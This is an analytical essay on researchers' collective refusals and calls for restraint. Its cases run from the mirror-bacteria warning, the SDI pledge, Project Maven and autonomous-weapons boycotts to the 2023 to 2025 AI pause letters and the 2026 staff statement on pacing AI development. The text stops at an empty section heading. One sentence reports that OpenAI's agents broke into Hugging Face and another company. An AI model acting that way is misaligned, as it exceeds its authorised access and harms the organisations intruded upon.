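No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and WHO sees few likely benefits from them beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. They might be used to make mirror drugs, but chemists could make those drugs in other ways. Creating a mirror bacterium would cost an estimated half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025). The American grants of 2019 came to less than 1% of that. Few laboratories could attempt this without large grants, so a handful of major funders could probably block most open attempts. In 1974, by contrast, Berg asked colleagues to put off experiments they could have done almost immediately.

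Restraint may become harder to maintain. The UN advisory board expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could try. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass says he can imagine a drug company promising to build a "completely safe" mirror organism. Kalra and colleagues add that someone might want one as a weapon, believing they could control it.

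If nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2050, the warning might be the reason, but the project might also have proved too difficult or too expensive to be worth doing. Evans questions whether making one is even possible. According to Noema's summary, the technical report predicts that well-intentioned research would probably produce mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. If that is right, the warning could matter a great deal, but the prediction comes from the same people who issued the warning.

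Adamala and others who had worked towards mirror cells, or hoped to, no longer want anyone to make them, which is the best evidence so far that the warning has had an effect. Several funders have also ruled out paying for the work. Neither fact shows whether anyone would otherwise have made one. If the warning fails, that might become clear only when it is too late, because Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early signs and warn that the first successful experiment could already be impossible to contain.

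## Refusing military work: Star Wars, Project Maven and autonomous weapons

Scientists lose little by giving up work on mirror bacteria, because hardly anyone is offering to fund it. Governments pay well for weapons research, and if one researcher turns the money down, they can offer it to another. In 1985 American academics began promising to refuse such money. In 2018 Google employees demanded that their company leave a military project, and AI researchers promised not to help build weapons that select targets without human intervention.

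### The Star Wars pledge

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to invent a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. In 1984 the program opened an office to fund research at universities and small companies. *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the anti-war science magazine *Science for the People*, reports that this office soon boasted of an "immediate and overwhelming" response from academics and businesses.

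Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell University, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, started campaigning against SDI grants in May 1985. According to Physics Today, Cornell responded by requiring applicants for SDI money to state that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. In June Gronlund and Wright began circulating a pledge. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, also collected signatures.

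In a version of the pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that anyone who took the money would lend their university's name to the programme just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win votes in Congress. The pledge was therefore meant to deprive SDI of political support as well as researchers.

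By May 1986 about 3,700 university faculty and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 top-ranked physics departments. The total later passed 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide, including more than 3,000 in Japan.

SDI did not run short of researchers. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the university office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. On those figures, the office could still have spent its budget if nine in ten applicants had withdrawn. Science for the People reports that while the pledge was spreading, SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in 1982 prices. It fell to $101 million the next year.

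James Ionson, who ran the university office, said that most signers worked in fields SDI didn't need. He had an interest in playing the pledge down, but a physicist who studied galaxies did give up very little by signing. For researchers in fields SDI did need, the money was tempting even if they cared nothing for missile defence. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell electrical engineer who saw SDI simply as a way to pay for his work on semiconductor crystals.

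The pledge may still have lowered the quality of the research, though quality is harder to measure than the number of applicants. Ionson had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, but when many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one".

Some people gave up more than a grant they might never have sought. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military software, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day, because he thought nobody could build a shield that the country could trust. For staff at government and industrial laboratories, refusing SDI work could mean resigning. More than 2,100 of them instead signed a letter urging Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the boycott signers' concern about the programme but warned against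 putting pressure on colleagues.

Congress allowed SDI's budget to grow less than Reagan wanted. For 1987 he asked for $4.8 billion and got $3.5 billion, still more than three times the 1983 budget. Richard Scribner, writing in The Scientist that year, attributed this to the programme's declining technical credibility and legislators' anger at the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Physics Today's *SDI* also pointed to doubts about what was affordable and possible. In April 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least ten years of research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work.

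All of this would have hurt SDI even without a pledge. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott had contributed, though they could not say how much. The magazine sympathized with the boycott and tended to overrate such protests. It also credited the Göttingen declaration of 1957 with ending a West German bomb project that the government had not started. Better evidence comes from Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI. In 1985 he dismissed his opponents as "only a few diehards". A year later he admitted that "we're losing a little bit" and said the signature campaign was having a lot of impact.

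The pledge probably worked mainly as a very large opinion poll of physicists. Because of it, officials had difficulty describing critics as a fringe, and sceptical legislators had something to cite. It also inspired a pledge against research on biological and chemical weapons, which drew several hundred signatures in its first two months in 1987.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The academics had promised not to apply for new money, whereas Google's staff in 2018 were objecting to a contract that their employer already had. The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video as part of choosing targets. Google insisted that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News.

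More than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the New York Times published in April. The Hill's *Google employees urge company to drop Pentagon A.I. work* quotes their demands that Google cancel its part in Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Academics published a letter supporting the employees. Google's managers defended the contract at first, and several employees resigned.

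Google then decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This fell short of the second demand because, as casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (2018) noted, the company said it would still work with the military.

Few letters have changed a company's conduct so quickly. Google needed the signers and could not easily replace them, and some had shown they would leave. Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the protest also made Google wary of other defence projects.

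But Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The change of contractors may have delayed Maven, but Google's employees could not stop the military from using AI in this way. Their effect on Google did not last either. In February 2025, less than seven years after publishing its principles, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance.

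### Autonomous weapons and the boycott of KAIST

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In July 2015, thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 100 founders of AI and robotics companies sent a similar letter to the United Nations in 2017. In both letters, the signatories appealed to governments but made no commitments of their own.

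The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) went further. Its signers agreed to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals, among them Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, had signed when the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge in July 2018, and its page now counts 5,218 signatures. None of the organisations named in the announcement was a major arms manufacturer. The pledge has no procedure for checking whether signers keep their word, and it leaves them to judge what counts as support.

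A much smaller group got a quicker result that spring. In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018) declared a boycott. The signers, eventually 56 researchers from 30 countries, would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for this assurance privately and had not received it.

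According to *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), the boycott of KAIST became public on 4 April. The next day the university's president, Sung-Chul Shin, stated that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that it would do no research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The boycott was over by 9 April.

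The boycotters were withholding their own collaboration, which they controlled. KAIST could not easily replace them, because they included some of the best-known people in the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also named one institution, made one demand and said exactly what would end the boycott.

It is less clear that the boycott changed any research. KAIST denied ever having planned such weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, although Korean media had described projects on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. KAIST gave up nothing if it was telling the truth, and if it wasn't, the researchers had no way to find out because they had asked only for a promise, not inspections. The letter also did not define "meaningful human control", which is a vague phrase.

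### The UN talks in 2026

Governments were discussing autonomous weapons at the UN before the 2015 letter, and began formal talks in November 2017. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 21 November 2026, a week-long UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended without a commitment to binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.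 Campaigners also blamed the United States.

Support for restrictions has grown. Walsh and colleagues counted 22 countries in favour of a ban in early 2018, and the pledge published that summer listed 30. By 2026, most countries supported work towards a treaty, according to campaigners at the talks. The researchers' letters may have helped, alongside years of lobbying by groups such as Stop Killer Robots. But the governments that matter most are those developing the weapons, and under the consensus rule a majority cannot overrule them.

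Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few instances in conflict zones, though not widely. It is hard to credit the pledge for this limited use, since armies can hire engineers who never signed it.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In early 2026 the two sides were negotiating over how the military could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

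In late February, staff at those two companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter's request that company leaders "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. The employees wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". They treated the dispute as an assurance game, in which each company would refuse if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

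Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February. The organisers verified signatures but let people withhold their names from the public. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. That is a tiny share of the nearly 200,000 people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, though most of them do not build AI models.

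The letter showed employees where their counterparts stood, but executives would make the decision. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on 27 February that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company shared Anthropic's limits. His statement seemed to settle OpenAI's position. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed that same day, and within hours OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected.

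OpenAI then faced staff dissent and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026), and renegotiated it within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a new clause barring the military from intentionally using OpenAI's system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned anyway. The protests seem to have won a concession on surveillance, but OpenAI kept the contract.

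Google took longer to decide. In April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on another letter, which asked Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) put the number of signatories at about 600, and it later reached around a thousand. Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces.

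Google's agreement says that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

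Google DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons. The agreement does not necessarily break that pledge, and one DeepMind researcher said that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. But according to Turner, Google cannot veto a particular use, so it may be unable to keep the pledge if such models become small and fast enough. Musk had also signed the pledge, and his company xAI accepted similar terms.

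Anthropic continued to refuse. The government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation previously applied only to foreign companies. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in Anthropic's support. In August a California judge ruled the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic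 was considering a further challenge.

The letter could have worked only if executives at Google and OpenAI preferred a joint refusal to a contract. Their behaviour suggests that they did not, or that the Pentagon changed their minds by showing them the consequences of refusing. If all three companies had refused, the military would have been left without most of the best American models, and the companies would have had a much stronger position than Google had over Maven. But Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would still have had suppliers.

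Google's staff had also lost some of the power they had in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, she said, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 contract. Even so, employees of rival AI companies signed another joint statement that July, about the pace of AI development.

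## The public calls to pause AI, 2023 to 2025

People outside the AI companies had been asking them to slow down for more than three years before the companies' own employees made the same request in July 2026. Two American non-profits organised the three best-known appeals. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the first and third, and the Center for AI Safety wrote the second.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
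|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Who should act | AI companies, or governments if the companies would not | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Signatures at or near release | More than 1,100 | More than 350 | More than 700 |
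| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

### What the first letter asked companies to stop

A company makes a language model in a training run, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the text well. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In March 2023 the frontier model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the date on FLI's letter.

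The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed that labs and outside experts use the halt to write shared safety rules, and that independent auditors check that companies followed them. The letter did not ask for a halt to existing products or most AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that at most four organisations could have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 within six months. He also thought training was the right stage to restrict, because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, whereas small groups can build on a finished model on their own.

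According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several other non-profits. The remaining signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

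The list of signatories was unreliable at first. People shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters signed it in other people's names. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell found false entries for Bill Gates, the rapper Ja Rule and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman's name reappeared after the institute had removed it and tightened its checks. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also reports false signatures for Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute stopped displaying new names while its staff caught up.

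By September 2023 the letter listed more than 30,000 signatures. *Why They're Worried* gives over 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication, a figure that may include names the institute had not yet vetted. The count fell from 33,705 in February 2026, according to a cached copy described in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, to 31,810 on the letter's page that August.

The heads of the leading labs did not sign. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

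### Signing without expecting a pause

Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, explained his signature in the blog post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He called the hope that technology giants would slow down "slim", but signed to alert the public. He said he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before competition over chatbots intensified. He worried mostly about people using AI to manipulate politics or concentrate power. He thought long-term risks mattered but were too uncertain to justify neglecting present harms.

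Many other signatories felt much the same. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the letter could reach the public.

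Three-quarters of the people they contacted did not reply, so the sample may overrepresent signatories with reservations they wanted to explain. But a debate held later that year among people worried about AI also suggests that signatories had reservations. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that although many participants had signed the letter, the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, which he called a compromise "that nobody really supported".

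This made the letter a poor way to solve an assurance game. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought companies were unlikely to pause partly because they did not trust one another to do so. Thousands of signatures from people who did not expect a pause gave the companies little reason to trust one another.

### The objections of 2023

Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. The linguist Emily Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". FLI replied that no known law of nature prevents machines from matching human abilities, but admitted that it might be wrong about how soon they would. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so FLI was right to expect rapid progress. Whether people can keep control of such systems is a separate question, and the letter said little about how they would lose it.

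Bender had another reason to object, because the letter cited a paper on the harms of language models that she had written with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, in the same paragraph as the loss of control over civilisation. Zvi, who supported the letter, wished it had kept these worries apart because they need different remedies. Many signatories cared most about the same present harms as Mitchell, so the two sides disagreed less about AI than the public argument suggested.

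The third objection was that a pause would help China, or whichever companies ignored it. Alexander pointed out that the labs most concerned about safety were the most likely to comply. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which was probably true. But FLI also wrote that the policies it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Companies would therefore have to extend the pause or let it end before those policies were ready, and if they extended it, FLI's reassurance about rivals would no longer hold.

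The pause would also have been hard to enforce. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power and applying the pause above some threshold, an idea regulators later adopted. But in 2023 OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 had needed, so outsiders could not have set the threshold precisely at its level. Better training methods also let companies train more powerful models with the same computation. Even with a perfect threshold, someone would have had to inspect the companies' computers.

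Alexander also raised the problem of compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies might train much stronger models as soon as it ended, leaving less time to find faults in intermediate ones. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but Zvi reasonably thought six months was too short for it to matter much.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety avoided most of these disputes by not asking for any specific action. Its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

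Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had stood by FLI's letter when other researchers it cited disowned it. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he did not want his own statement to include "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because he thought that would dilute the message. The centre first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The text then spread to staff at the major labs. The centre checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

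Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Bengio, who two months earlier had stressed the uncertainty of long-term risks. Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun argued that superhuman AI did not belong near the top of a list of threats to humanity because it did not exist yet. CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face had signed either.

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. After it, nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders worried about extinction. But the lab leaders gave up nothing by signing. Altman had already told the Senate that advanced AI needed regulation. Each company could see from the statement that its rivals took the danger seriously, but not whether any of them would hold back because of it.

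### What the companies did

None of the leading companies paused. On 10 May 2023, less than two months into the six months that FLI had asked for, Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. OpenAI did not promise a pause, although it would have given up little by doing so if, as Altman said, it was not training a successor anyway.

Musk signed the letter while setting up a competing AI company. On 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, he registered the company that became xAI. He announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to FLI, although Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter and dismissed the idea that Musk was trying to slow a competitor. Musk had made no promise to pause, and xAI was in no position to train anything stronger than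 GPT-4 that spring. But a new company would have gained from a halt that applied only to the leading companies, and his signature made it easy to dismiss the letter as a commercial manoeuvre.

There is no good evidence that the letter slowed AI development. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down but admitted that nobody could know. The pause might have changed little even if companies had fully complied. Zvi expected them to keep collecting data, improving their methods and refining existing models during a pause, and Alexander reported a common view that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

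The letter may have had slightly more influence on the direction of the companies' work. In September 2023, three days before FLI's six months ran out, Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. But each company wrote its own, and none had to satisfy the independent auditors FLI had wanted. The companies were also moving this way before the letter. OpenAI had let an outside group test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

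### What governments did

When the six months expired, the Future of Life Institute claimed progress with governments. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, and mentions the British summit on AI safety planned for Bletchley Park that November. In the same document Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". The dates support parts of both accounts.

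| | Already under way in March 2023 | After the letter | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021; member states' text covering general-purpose AI, December 2022 | Parliament added duties for makers of large models, June 2023; final deal, December 2023 | Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | No summit announced | Britain announced it in June 2023 and held it in November | The US and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, February 2025 |
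| US federal policy | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks, January 2023 | White House meeting, May 2023; voluntary company commitments, July; executive order, October | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

The letter arrived while the European Union was negotiating a law on AI, and the European Parliament's lead negotiators were already circulating draft rules for general-purpose AI in mid-March. In April, twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the law published an open letter replying to FLI's. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for the large models underlying products such as ChatGPT. Their reply is the most direct evidence that FLI's letter reached people who were writing a law. The letter probably made them more confident in pressing for such rules, but they already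 had the idea, and ChatGPT's popularity was also putting pressure on them. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the rules with self-regulation. The final law put extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold similar in kind to the one FLI had proposed for its pause.

British policy changed faster. On 29 March 2023, as the letter was making headlines, the government published plans for AI that involved no new law or regulator. Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI's gravest risks. FLI's letter may have contributed, but so may Sunak's meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May and the extinction statement, which came out eight days before his announcement. In April, the twelve European legislators had also asked for a world summit, though they wanted the American president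 and the head of the European Commission to call it.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also created an institute to test frontier models, and the institute still exists under a slightly different name. The diplomatic agreement had weakened by the follow-up summit in Paris, which gave much more attention to AI's economic promise. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris declaration.

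The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of safety tests. The White House could draw on the risk framework from January and the promises it had obtained from companies in July, so the letter was at most one influence among several. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which he could do without asking Congress.

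One small effect is easier to trace. FLI says UNESCO used the letter to urge member states to apply the agency's existing principles on AI ethics more quickly.

The letter probably helped to bring these discussions forward, but no government imposed the moratorium it had asked for.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its third text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It was almost as short as the Center for AI Safety's sentence but demanded far more. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

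Most of the early signatories in 2023 came from technology and academia. This time the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates alongside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. FLI reported over 15,000 by the end of that day, and Oxford Global Resources' *Mounting Public Support for Superintelligence Bans and Regulation* (2025) reported more than 120,000 by mid-December.

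Later signature totals for the statement differ. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives 134,015 in its list of open letters, while the statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By then, FLI was checking signatures more thoroughly than in March 2023. It now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names it publishes. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration of support.

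The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings because it does not say how anyone would satisfy its conditions. The 2015 gene-editing summit's call for "broad societal consensus" had the same weakness. The definition of superintelligence also differs between the statement, which describes AI that beats humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and FLI's announcement, which sets the considerably lower bar of "most".

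FLI published a poll alongside the statement. It found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since someone can dislike unregulated development, or have no opinion about it, without opposing the race. The 64% figure is better evidence, though the campaign's organiser published the poll.

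The heads of the leading labs, three of whom had signed the extinction statement, did not sign the new one. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were all missing, although Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, had signed. In 2023 the lab heads had been able to call AI dangerous and keep building it, but they had a clear reason not to sign a statement that asked for a ban on superintelligence, which several of their companies openly aimed to create.

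Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that the statement gave no details of how a prohibition would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Alexander replied that a consensus can motivate people to work out the details. He had a point, since the following month a group of researchers published a draft international agreement to postpone superintelligence. But no government adopted the prohibition, and no leading company gave up the goal of building superintelligence.

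The two organisations continued their public appeals in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which had requested no specific action in 2023, prepared to deliver a new statement to legislators in Washington and Brussels. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the statement, promoted by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. FLI turned its attention to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In September, Brakel's (2026) *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* urged pressure on companies to limit the practice. By then some companies had themselves begun to delay training.

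## AI companies slow themselves: the staff statement and training delays of 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its safety policy. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. It also cited the lack of government regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had become dangerous enough to require a halt.

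The same distrust between rivals had made a pause unlikely in 2023. But by the end of August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some training without an agreement between them.

### What the staff asked for

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research. They worried that recursive self-improvement might advance AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

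The staff who signed the statement made no promises themselves and did not ask any company to slow down that summer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" in an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted the option to pause later, with support from someone outside the industry.

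The list opened with about 1,130 names, passed 1,200 the next day and later passed 1,300. The signatories were much more senior than the technology workers who had signed earlier protests. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

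OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Google's employees had opposed their managers over Project Maven in 2018, whereas many of the people who signed in 2026 were managers. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, as Axios reported. The statement is therefore better evidence that the people running frontier research would accept a slowdown in principle than of what ordinary staff would have asked for on their own.

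John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. But like the extinction statement of 2023, it gave companies no reason to think their rivals would hold back, and left it to the US government to provide one.

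### The first partial pauses

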